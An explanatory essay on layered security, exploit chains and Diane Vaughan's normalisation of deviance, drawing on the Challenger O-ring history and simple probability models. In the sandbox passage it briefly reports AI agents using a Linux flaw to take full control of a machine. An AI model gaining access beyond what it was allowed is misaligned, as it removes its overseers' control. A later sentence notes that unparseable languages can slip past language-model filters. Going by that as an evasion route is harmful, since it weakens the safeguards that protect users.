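# Normalisation of deviance in layered security: why exploit chains keep appearing

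## What are defence in depth, exploit chains and the normalisation of deviance?

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. A layer may be a machine, a piece of software, a rule or a person. An exploit chain is an attack that gets through such a system by using two or more flaws in sequence, each giving the access needed to exploit the next. Normalisation of deviance is a sociologist's term for a group slowly coming to accept departures from its own standard because no disaster has followed them. The three are connected in a common situation, where an organisation learns that one layer has failed, sees that another held, and carries on as before.

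### From trenches to reactors to computers

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the military. In *Defense in Depth*, Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces it to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to stop enemy breakthroughs. During the Second World War, those responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, borrowed the metaphor. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, spare cooling and power, and a second backup shutdown system, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The earliest use of the present phrase that Wellock finds is in a 1958 description of plutonium extraction at Hanford. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian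 reactors in a letter to Congress, and it stayed in use.

Nuclear engineers later defined the idea more exactly. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes five levels. The first prevents abnormal operation, the second detects and controls it, the third activates dedicated safety systems, the fourth limits a severe accident, and the fifth is the emergency response outside the plant. Each level takes over when the one before it fails. The group called the independence of the levels a key element, and it worried about fires, floods and earthquakes because any of these could both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it.

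Computing adopted both the phrase and the reasoning. NIST, the US standards institute, defines defence in depth in its glossary as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across several layers of an organisation. EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)* adds a purpose that the trenches also served, which is to slow an attacker down so that defenders have time to notice and respond.

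On 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, but the fourth, a low-voltage switch, held. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) cites the case as a warning against relying on one layer of defence, or even a handful, where failure would be catastrophic.

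Goldsboro was a near miss, an event in which at least one layer failed and a later one, or luck, prevented the harm. A near miss can be read as a success or as a warning. The bomb had four mechanisms so that some of them could fail, and in that sense the design worked. But a single accident removed three layers almost at once, so the bomb had much less protection than a count of four suggested. Both readings fit the facts, though the warning is more useful to someone deciding whether to fly the next bomber.

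### Three layers at an invented company

Tarn Freight is an invented haulage company whose staff manage deliveries through a web portal. The portal is connected to a database that holds every customer's address and bank details. Tarn protects the database with three layers. First, a login check admits only people who have a password and a code from their phone. Second, each dispatcher's account can read only the day's deliveries. Third, a monitoring program records what every account does and alerts an engineer to unusual activity, such as a request for bank details from a dispatcher's account.

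Suppose the portal software contains a flaw, and in November a stranger uses it to get in without a password. The stranger can now see what a dispatcher sees. When the stranger requests the bank details, the system refuses and sends an alert, and an engineer closes the session. Tarn has lost a page of delivery times. Afterwards the engineers learn that the portal's maker has already published a fix, but installing it means shutting the portal for a night in the busiest season of the year. Because the other two layers worked, the engineers put off the installation until January.

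In December a second stranger gets in through the same flaw in the login page. This one also knows of a flaw in the server's operating system that turns a restricted account into an administrator's. Tarn's engineers had heard of that flaw but ranked it low, reasoning that only someone with an account could use it. As administrator, the intruder can switch off the monitoring, the third layer, without needing a flaw in it, and then copies the whole database.

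Neither flaw would have been enough alone. The login flaw by itself exposed a page of Tarn's delivery times, and the operating-system flaw was useless to an outsider. The engineers twice decided to wait, and each decision looked reasonable on the assumption that the other layer would hold.

### The vocabulary of the attack

Both of Tarn's mistakes are vulnerabilities, flaws in software or configuration that let someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The December attack was an exploit chain, with each flaw as a link. A patch is the maker's fix for a vulnerability, and the patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching the systems that need it. Tarn's patch gap was still open when the second stranger arrived.

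If no fix had existed yet, the login flaw would have been a zero-day. Definitions of the term vary slightly. NIST's *zero day attack* covers only previously unknown flaws, while VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from the glossary of Virginia's state IT agency, also includes flaws with no available fix. The wider definition suits the study of layers better, because what matters to Tarn is whether it could have fixed the flaw. Tarn could not have fixed a zero-day, so only the remaining layers would have stood between the stranger and the database.

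A sandbox is a closed compartment in which a program can run without touching the rest of the machine. If Tarn's portal opened documents from customers, a careful engineer would have it open them in a sandbox, so that an intruder who took over the program would gain little. Dispatchers get restricted accounts for the same reason. Privilege escalation is the step from limited rights to greater ones, as when the December intruder became an administrator. SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026) mentions an example involving AI agents, which reportedly used a Linux flaw to gain full control of a machine inside an OpenAI environment.

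A vulnerability's severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) runs from 0 to 10. In September 2026 Cisco gave a 10.0 to a flaw in its Identity Services Engine, which controls who may enter a network. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Flags Actively Exploited Cisco ISE Flaw With No Workaround*, someone without an account could use the flaw to bypass the login, run commands with complete control, and possibly remove the evidence from the device. In Tarn's terms, one flaw defeated the login check, the restricted account and any monitoring that kept its records on the same machine. Cisco advised administrators who suspected an attack to check logs stored elsewhere.

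Most flaws do much less, and because the score rates each one by itself, it doesn't reflect what they can do together. An escalation flaw tends to score lower if an attacker needs an account to use it, but at Tarn the login flaw had already provided one. Real intruders combine flaws in the same way. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) describes an attack on Ivanti's remote-access appliances that used three flaws together, two of which had official repair deadlines eleven days apart.

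Those deadlines come from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw qualifies when it has a standard identifier, a clear remedy and reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to. A researcher's demonstration is not enough. The list is deliberately short. CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* compares the first thousand entries with about 250,000 vulnerabilities known to the agency, or roughly one in 250. UZCERT's *CISA KEV Catalog Expands* gives 311 entries at the launch in November 2021 and 1,484 in December 2025.

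Some of the flaws in CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* are old. One, in Adobe's BlazeDS, has an identifier from 2009 but was added in March 2022. The catalogue was only a few months old then, so the late listing is little help in dating the first attacks. But CISA gave federal agencies six months to deal with the flaw, presumably because it thought some of them might still be running the faulty version.

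In June 2026 CISA (2026) directed those agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer the rest. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports that agencies no longer have to set priorities by severity score. Instead, they weigh whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether success would give partial or total control. They must fix the worst flaws within three days and check for intruders who may already be inside. These factors are a better guide than the score alone, but all four describe one flaw on one machine. They reflect combinations of flaws only if attackers have already used the flaw in one and CISA has listed it.

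### Slices of cheese

The best-known model of layered protection comes from the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared the defences of a hospital, an aircraft or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but when the holes in many slices briefly line up, a hazard can pass through them all and cause harm. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, reports that the model took about ten years to reach its familiar form and credits the direct influence of the engineer John Wreathall.

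Reason gave two sources for the holes. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and may lie dormant for years. A tired engineer at Tarn dismissing an alert is an active failure. Buying a portal that nobody can repair without closing it for a night creates a latent condition, as does a staffing plan that leaves one tired engineer to read the alerts. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target because an organisation can find and correct them before anything goes wrong.

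One cause can also open holes in several slices. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, from a US health agency, gives the example of a hurried technician who hangs an X-ray film backwards and a hurried surgeon who does not notice. Haste weakens both checks, so the holes line up more often than if they opened independently.

The model is also harder to apply to security because attackers are trying to get through the defences. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the model as drawing attention to randomness rather than deliberate action, with holes that open and close at random. Reason's own examples do include deliberate acts, such as the Chernobyl operators switching off one safety system after another, but those operators were not trying to blow up the reactor. An attacker searches for holes that line up, whereas a hazard would pass through them only by chance.

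If Tarn's monitoring stops for ten minutes every night while the server restarts, an accident at a random moment has about a 0.7 per cent chance of falling within those minutes, but an intruder who has learned of the restart can choose them every time. An intruder also doesn't need all the holes to be open at once. Someone who has got through the login page can wait quietly in a dispatcher's account for weeks until a flaw turns up in the next layer. Once inside that layer, they can make a hole in the one after.

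A record without incidents is therefore weaker evidence in security than in ordinary safety work. If a valve has survived a thousand cycles, that is some evidence that it will survive the next one. But a login flaw may have done no harm for a thousand days only because no capable attacker has looked for it yet, so its record is little guide to what will happen when one does.

### Four ways to leave a flaw in place

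The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It is the process in which a group gradually comes to see departures from its own standard as acceptable because no disaster has followed. Each departure that ends without harm becomes a reason to accept the next.

Not every open flaw is a case of normalisation of deviance. If Tarn's engineers do not know that the login page is faulty, the problem is ignorance, and the remedy is to look harder for flaws. Or Tarn might require staff to install every patch within fourteen days, and an engineer who finds the rule tiresome might skip a patch and record it as installed. This is deliberate rule-breaking, because the engineer knows the standard, knows that colleagues still hold to it, and hides the breach.

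A risk acceptance is a recorded decision to leave a known weakness in place, including the reason and the name of the person responsible. At Tarn, the head of IT might write a note accepting responsibility for leaving the portal unpatched until 10 January because of the Christmas trade, with an engineer watching the alerts overnight until then. CISA allows similar decisions on a larger scale by letting agencies defer fixes for low-risk flaws. Such decisions are a normal part of running computers, but a form can be filled in without much thought. In Mascellino's report, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who would make sure that agencies carry out real risk assessments rather than just tick a compliance box.

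Normalisation would happen gradually. The first time Tarn misses the fourteen-day limit, the engineers hold a meeting about it. Nothing bad happens. The next delay gets an email, and the one after that isn't discussed. Within two years everyone at Tarn understands that the portal runs a few months behind in winter, and a newcomer who brings up the fourteen-day rule is told that it is more of a target. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, but the engineers have relaxed the standard without realising it.

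Writers on security do not always distinguish the last case from rule-breaking. Bruce Schneier's 2016 essay *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* described a process in which flagrant violations of procedure become normal even though everyone involved knows better. A commenter, AlanS, objected that this conflicted with Vaughan's analysis, and quoted a 2002 paper of hers in which the shuttle's engineers examined each anomaly and found technical grounds for tolerating it. The passages he quoted seem to support the objection. The distinction matters in practice because discipline may deter an engineer who falsely ticks a box but will do little for a team that sincerely believes it is within the rules.

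Risk acceptance is harder to distinguish from normalisation of deviance. Tarn's note about the Christmas trade is sound in its first year. But if the head of IT renews it every year with the same wording, and the only new argument is that last winter went well, the process Vaughan described is under way even though the paperwork is in order. One workable test is to compare current practice with the standard the group wrote down earlier, and ask what new evidence, apart from the absence of harm, justified the change.

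The IAEA group set a strict rule for reactors that having several elements of defence in depth does not justify continuing to operate with one of them missing. Few companies could follow that rule for their computers, as known vulnerabilities number in the hundreds of thousands and a government agency advises its own departments to put off many of the repairs. Some failed layers will always be awaiting repair while the system relies on the others. If designers build in layers because they expect single failures, when does tolerating such failures become dangerous?

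## How did NASA come to accept damage to one seal because there was a second?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, in *The Cause of the Accident* (1986), traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. Each of these joints had two seals, so that the second could hold if the first failed. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had been finding damage to first seals since 1981, and the second seal was one of their reasons for continuing to fly.

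### Two rings in one joint

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Where two cases met, a tongue on one fitted into a slot on the other, and two rubber O-rings, the primary and the secondary, sealed the gap. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, Thiokol borrowed much of the joint's design from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with one ring in each joint. The Titan had tightly fitting insulation to keep most of the pressure off its ring, but the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them and had to take the pressure themselves.

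Thiokol had first proposed two different kinds of seal, one against a flat face of the metal and one in the bore. It argued that they would back each other up better because they depended on different manufacturing tolerances. Later, with NASA's agreement, it switched to two bore seals, partly because they made the rocket easier to assemble. The joint still had two seals, but they now shared more weaknesses.

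In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that the pressure would squeeze the metal more tightly onto the rings. Instead the two sides of the joint bent apart by up to 52 thousandths of an inch (1.3 mm), an effect later called joint rotation. Thiokol doubted that it would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. In a report that October he called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", and in a memo he drafted in January 1979 he warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal altogether. The Commission found no reply to the memo.

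In November 1980 NASA entered the joint on its list of critical parts as "Criticality 1R". The "1" meant that total failure could destroy the shuttle, and the "R" meant that there was a backup. But according to the entry, nobody could verify the backup once pressure in the motor had passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum.

### How damage became acceptable

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. The designers had not expected gas to touch the rings, yet nobody discussed the damage in the reviews before the next flight. Over the following year, Marshall's managers concluded from further tests that the secondary ring stopped working once the joint had opened. On 17 December 1982 they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, a single point of failure. NASA's rules required most systems to survive one failure, so headquarters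 signed a waiver in March 1983.

Many of those responsible kept relying on the second seal after it had officially stopped counting as a backup. Glynn Lunney, a former shuttle programme manager who had helped to approve the waiver, told the Commission that he had expected both seals to work unless the parts fitted together badly. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one working seal, said he had thought the joint was already 1R. Several documents at NASA and Thiokol still used the old 1R label long after the change.

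Damage to the rings became common from February 1984. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. With that margin of 0.005 inches, NASA approved the next flight at its top review. The leak test probably contributed to the damage. Technicians checked the rings by blowing air into the space between them, and they had raised the pressure so that the putty could not mask a bad seal. The stronger blast made holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas through to the primary ring. Damage in the field joints, which crews assembled at the launch site, occurred once in the first nine flights, but on more than half of the missions after the test pressure reached 200 pounds per square inch.

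The flight of 24 January 1985 took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch up to then. Gas blew past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. In its analysis, Thiokol said that low temperature had made this more likely and called the condition undesirable but acceptable. The 18-page briefing had been cut to one page by the time it reached NASA's top review. That page left out temperature and gave redundancy as a reason for accepting the risk, although NASA had formally declared the joint non-redundant more than two years earlier.

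The worst damage came in April 1985, at the joint between a booster and its nozzle. The primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The secondary ring held, but it lost 0.032 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which on paper barred further flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He understood a constraint to mean that the problem had to be reconsidered at each review. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the burnt ring had disproved the erosion analysis for nozzle joints and should have cast doubt on the similar analysis for field joints. Mulloy replied that a bad ring had passed the nozzle joint's lower-pressure leak test, and that field joints were already tested at the higher pressure.

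The backup seal worked in this near miss, but it was in a nozzle joint, where the backup was more dependable than in a field joint. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Then, in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the secondary ring in a nozzle joint would seal but the one in a field joint might not. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but still concluded that it was safe to keep flying.

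### Why cold could defeat both rings

When a booster ignited, the pressure inside it reached its full level in about 600 milliseconds and forced the sides of each joint apart. To keep the gap closed, the rings had to spring outwards as fast as the metal moved away. In August 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that the secondary ring in a field joint would probably seal if it was needed in the first 170 milliseconds. Its chances of sealing fell after that and were slight beyond 330 milliseconds. If the primary ring failed late, the joint would already have opened too far for the secondary ring to help.

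Cold rubber springs back more slowly. In a bench test that imitated the opening joint, Thiokol found that a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The 2.4 seconds was four times as long as the whole ignition phase, which suggests that the backup seal was doubtful even on a warm day.

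The Commission's table lists the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints as 31°F (about −1°C). Both rings were made of the same rubber, were at much the same temperature, and had to seal against the same moving metal. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition or event weakens several layers together, as the bomber accident at Goldsboro did.

NASA could have spotted the effect of cold in its own records. The Commission found heat damage on three of the twenty flights launched with joints at 66°F or above, and on all four launched at 63°F or below. But on the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights that had suffered damage, and those showed no pattern.

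At a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the joints below 53°F. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Mulloy challenged the advice and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, voted without the engineers and came back in favour of launching. Even Boisjoly, one of the launch's strongest opponents, could not put a number on the danger. The Commission's chapter *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reports that he had been comfortable flying in normal conditions because the secondary ring worked as a backup in the first 170 milliseconds.

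### Each acceptance set the next standard

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1997) traces NASA's reliance on the second seal to the shuttle's first flight, in April 1981. The mission's success confirmed the engineers' view that the joint was an acceptable risk and that any problems called for a fix rather than a redesign. It also confirmed what Vaughan calls "the belief in redundancy", which became the "dominant ideology" of the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who worked on the joints.

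She found that the group's decisions followed a repeating sequence. Someone officially acknowledged a sign of potential danger, the group reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. After each flight the engineers judged new damage against what they had accepted last time. The original standard allowed no damage. By 1984 the test was whether erosion would stay under 0.090 inches. In 1985 a ring lost almost twice that much, which led to a launch constraint, but the constraint stopped no flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the engineers' experience to an elastic waistband because it stretched to include each larger departure from the standard.

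NASA's gradual acceptance of seal damage was hard to see from inside because the reviews were real, with tests, calculations and arguments about the results. An engineer who asked in 1984 whether the latest damage fell within past experience would have been told, truthfully, that it did. To notice the drift, someone had to ask why the seals were being damaged at all.

### Three causes

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why nobody broke the sequence. She begins with the work group, whose decisions over time produced its own culture. The signals of danger were often mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones. After the damage of August 1984, the next two missions had no seal trouble, so the engineers could think they understood it. Other signals looked weak. The cold of January 1985 was so unusual for Florida that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually the signals became routine,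 and eight of the nine flights of 1985 returned with some sign of heat or gas at the seals. Damage that frequent began to look like evidence that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

The work group operated within what she calls the culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for money each year and had promised a busy flight schedule, so it treated the shuttle, an experimental vehicle, as though it were in regular service. It stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate did not delay flights in the same way. Staff who had followed every rule also felt that they had done all they could for safety.

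Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for cases where an organisation's structure, rather than individuals hiding bad news, keeps overseers from seeing how serious a problem is. NASA's senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for analysis, and each level passed a shorter version upwards, as happened with the 18 pages in February 1985. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking. An outside safety panel was independent but visited only occasionally.

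Vaughan does not think any of these causes would have been enough alone. In passages of her book collected in Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, she writes that the culture of production and structural secrecy allowed the work group's culture to persist. Any group can come to accept a bad standard, but it keeps that standard for years only if outsiders want the work to continue and cannot easily see what has changed.

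### Mismanagement, a gamble or a mistake?

The Rogers Commission put more weight on managers and communication. It called the decision to launch flawed and thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. The top two levels of shuttle management did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. The Commission also found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks, apparently because they had got away with it last time. At a hearing in April 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called the decision-making "a kind of Russian roulette".

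The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the comparison with Russian roulette works only in hindsight. A player knows that the next pull of the trigger may be fatal, whereas NASA's staff judged the risk one launch at a time and believed each judgement was sound. Much of the evidence for this belief is testimony from people whose careers were at stake, and Vaughan herself, in the passages on Goodreads, warned that self-protection and the normal editing of memory had affected their accounts. But the briefings of February 1985, held before there was an accident to explain away, already gave redundancy as a reason to fly.

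Vaughan therefore has the better case about the state of mind of most of those involved, but Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette is still a good criticism of their reasoning. A player who survives one pull of the trigger learns little about the next chamber, whether or not he knows the gun is loaded. The engineers had more evidence than survival, since they measured every ring they recovered, but they calculated their limits without fully understanding how the joint worked.

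Vaughan's emphasis on people following the rules also needs some qualification, because some of the rules were plainly not working. NASA's rules required launch constraints to be reported to the second level of management, but Marshall did not report this one. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote to his project director, Allan McDonald, recommending closure of the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although Russell's team was still looking for a solution. Four days later McDonald asked NASA to close it. When the Commission's chairman asked Russell why he had recommended closure, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, an entry in the system marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later called an error. None of this looks like a plot.

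An older theory blamed groupthink, a wish for harmony that makes members of a close group suppress their doubts. According to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*, this was the dominant explanation until Vaughan's book appeared. Groupthink may help explain the silence at the end of the teleconference, when a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add. It explains less about the earlier years, when Ray and Thiokol's engineers argued over joint rotation without settling the matter.

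### The pattern returns with *Columbia*

After 1986 NASA replaced the managers responsible, reviewed its list of critical parts, brought astronauts into management and moved control of the programme to headquarters. It set up a new safety office, but Vaughan reports that the office never got the direct authority the Commission recommended. Local safety offices still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. Later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid other reforms.

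On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry. A large piece of insulating foam had come off its fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and breached the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole. The design did not allow for such impacts, yet foam may have come loose on every flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, since technicians could replace the broken tiles between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower classification than earlier ones, and later postponed the deadline for corrective action until after *Columbia*'s flight.

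While *Columbia* was in orbit, worried engineers asked for images of the wing, and managers refused. In 1986 Thiokol's engineers had in effect been asked to prove that a launch was unsafe. The team studying the foam faced the same demand for proof, which it could not meet without the images.

The Board found no trail of increasingly anxious memos about foam like the one Boisjoly and his colleagues had left about the seals. The engineers also made a different mistake with foam, assuming that the damage would stay minor rather than relying on a backup. *Columbia* therefore supports Vaughan's general theory more than it supports the particular lesson about layers.

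*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, so the Board's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation of it. That doesn't affect the flight records. The chapter also reverses the O-ring classifications, saying that NASA demoted the joint from Criticality 1 to 1R. The Rogers Commission's documents show that the rating went from 1R to the stricter 1, even as NASA loosened its standard for flying.

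### Objections to the concept

Hindsight can make any long series of decisions look as if it was leading to disaster. Engineers often learn by accepting departures from a prediction. They test the part, find that it can take more than they thought, and revise the limit. Most such revisions probably do no harm, and historians don't study them, so a theory based on two lost shuttles may exaggerate the danger of the practice.

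Vaughan tried to guard against hindsight by reconstructing what people knew and believed at each decision, before they knew the outcome. Vaughan (2006) recalls in *NASA Revisited* that she ended her book by predicting another accident, because the social causes of the first were still there. The prediction gives her explanation some support, though she gave no date or mechanism, and a vehicle as risky as the shuttle could easily have failed again for other reasons. Some of the evidence against the O-rings did not depend on hindsight. NASA had the temperature records, and since 1982 it had listed the joint among its critical parts as having no dependable backup.

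Other critics think the theory excuses people too easily. They argue that NASA chose a risky design and kept flying despite warnings, so it proves nothing to say that insiders found the risk acceptable. This would be a strong objection if Vaughan were defending the decision, but she aimed to explain it, and the Board's report insisted that individuals remain accountable for what they do. Her account matters when choosing a remedy, because dismissing the manager will not prevent the next accident if a competent successor would probably have made the same decision.

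The concept has also been used more loosely as it has become popular. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from a US health agency, attributes part of the problem to a tendency towards secrecy within silos, which is close to the deliberate concealment that Vaughan ruled out. Bruce Schneier's essay on computer security stretched the term to cover rules that everyone knowingly breaks. Some safety researchers complain more generally that catchy theories about famous disasters come to replace the details. These are reasons to use the term more strictly.

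On a strict reading, a case is normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense if it meets the conditions below. A disaster is not required, and the O-ring history had met every condition before *Challenger* was lost.

- The group had a standard of its own and knew that events had departed from it.
- Its members examined the departure and accepted it for reasons they believed, without hiding it from one another.
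- This happened repeatedly, and they judged each new departure against the last one they had accepted.
- They treated the absence of harm as evidence that the departure was safe.
- Pressure to keep working, and an organisation that hid the seriousness of the problem from its overseers, allowed the new standard to last.

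## How much protection do several layers give?

A backup, such as the second seal in a booster joint, is useful only when it would hold after the first layer had failed. The safety of the whole system therefore depends on how often the layers fail together, as well as how often each one fails.

### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose Tarn Freight, the invented haulage company, has three scanners for malicious email attachments, one at the mail provider, one on Tarn's server and one on the recipient's computer. Each misses 10 per cent of malicious attachments, and an attachment does harm only if all three miss it.

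The chance of that is a product of three numbers:

P(all miss) = P(provider misses) × P(server misses, given that the provider missed) × P(computer misses, given that both others missed)

This holds for any three layers. If the layers are independent, a miss by one scanner doesn't make a miss by the next more likely, so every factor is 0.1 and the product is 0.001. Tarn's scanners together would miss one malicious attachment in a thousand, and a fourth independent scanner would reduce that to one in ten thousand.

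Now suppose that 5 per cent of malicious attachments come in locked archives that none of the scanners can open. Each scanner still misses 10 per cent overall, so anyone who tested them one at a time would see no difference. To keep that average, each must miss about 5.3 per cent of the ordinary attachments (0.05 ÷ 0.95). All three together miss every locked archive and a tiny share of the rest:

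0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

An attachment's chance of passing all three scanners is now about 5 per cent, fifty times what it was before. An attachment that has passed the provider's scanner has a 53 per cent chance of passing the server's, and one that has passed both has a 95 per cent chance of passing the last.

A fourth scanner with the same blind spot would hardly help, since the total cannot fall below the share of attacks that every layer misses. Tarn would gain much more by finding a way to open most of the archives. If the share that nobody could open fell to 1 per cent, the total would fall to about 1.1 per cent, even if each scanner still missed 10 per cent overall. Even if only one attachment in a thousand could beat all three scanners, the risk would be double what the simple product gives.

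In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) give the example of language-model applications, where text in a language that one filter cannot parse may get past the next filter for the same reason. They still think the multiplication is the right place to start, because it shows which attacks face only one control and which face none.

The 5 per cent in Tarn's case also applies only to the mix of attachments that happened to arrive. Once attackers learn that locked archives get through, they can send only those, and the combined miss rate then approaches 100 per cent.

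### When the attacker keeps each gain

The great advantage of Tarn's three scanners is that even if one attachment passes the first two and fails at the last, the sender's next attachment still has to pass all three. If the scanners are independent and each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, the sender will need 1,000 attempts on average.

In the customer portal, by contrast, an intruder who gets past the login check has a dispatcher's account and can attack the next layer from there. If one attempt in ten succeeds at each layer, the intruder needs an average of 10 attempts per layer, or 30 for all three. A fourth layer would raise the sender's average from 1,000 attempts to 10,000, but the intruder's only from 30 to 40.

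The economist Herbert Simon used a similar comparison in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) to explain how complex things can arise in a reasonable time. He imagined a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar trying whole combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe were faulty and each dial clicked at its correct setting, the burglar could solve the dials one by one in about 500 tries.

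Simon also told a story of two watchmakers whose customers kept interrupting them by telephone. One built watches of a thousand parts that fell to pieces if he put them down unfinished. The other built stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, so he lost only a little work each time. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption was one in a hundred at each part, the first man would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. A foothold in a computer system is a stable sub-assembly. An exploit chain is practical partly because its links can be built and tested separately.

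Both figures for Tarn, 1,000 and 30, depend on assumptions that favour the attacker. Every attempt has a fresh 10 per cent chance at each layer, so the attacker must keep changing the attack, since a scanner that stopped a file yesterday will probably stop the same file today. Failed attempts carry no penalty, and the defenders neither learn from them nor repair anything. The figure of 30 also depends on the intruder knowing when a layer has been breached and never losing the position gained.

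Layers protect better when defenders monitor failed attempts. Suppose instead that they notice one failed attempt in ten and shut the attacker out for good. Each attempt at a layer then has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 9 per cent chance of being noticed and stopped, so the intruder's chance of passing that layer before being shut out is 10/19, or about 53 per cent. The chance of passing all three layers, one after another, is about 15 per cent. A sender who has to pass three scanners at once, with the same rate of detection, succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. If the defenders noticed every failure, both figures would drop to 0.1 per cent, which is the product of the three 10 per cent chances.

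In practice, defenders benefit from multiplication only if they can take away what an attacker has already gained. Closing the first stranger's session in November did this for Tarn, but only until the next intruder arrived.

### What a quiet year can tell

Suppose again that the three scanners are independent and that 100 malicious attachments arrive each year. If each scanner misses 10 per cent of them, the chance of a year without a breach is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. Then a bad update raises the provider's miss rate from 10 to 50 per cent. Tarn can now expect a breach about every two years instead of every ten, but the chance of a year without one falls only to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Even if the provider's scanner stopped working, more than a third of years would pass without a breach.

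A year without harm is therefore weak evidence that the layers are working. Someone who started the year thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that the provider's scanner had deteriorated should still put the chance at about 40 per cent at the end of it. The chance would fall below 5 per cent only after eight such years in a row.

Tarn could find out much sooner by counting the malicious attachments that reach its server. About ten a year would arrive when the provider's scanner was working properly, and about fifty a year after the bad update. Even if the engineers saw these numbers, they might miss the problem. The server's scanner would be stopping 45 attachments a year instead of nine, and they could easily take that as a sign that the server was doing well and overlook the failure at the provider.

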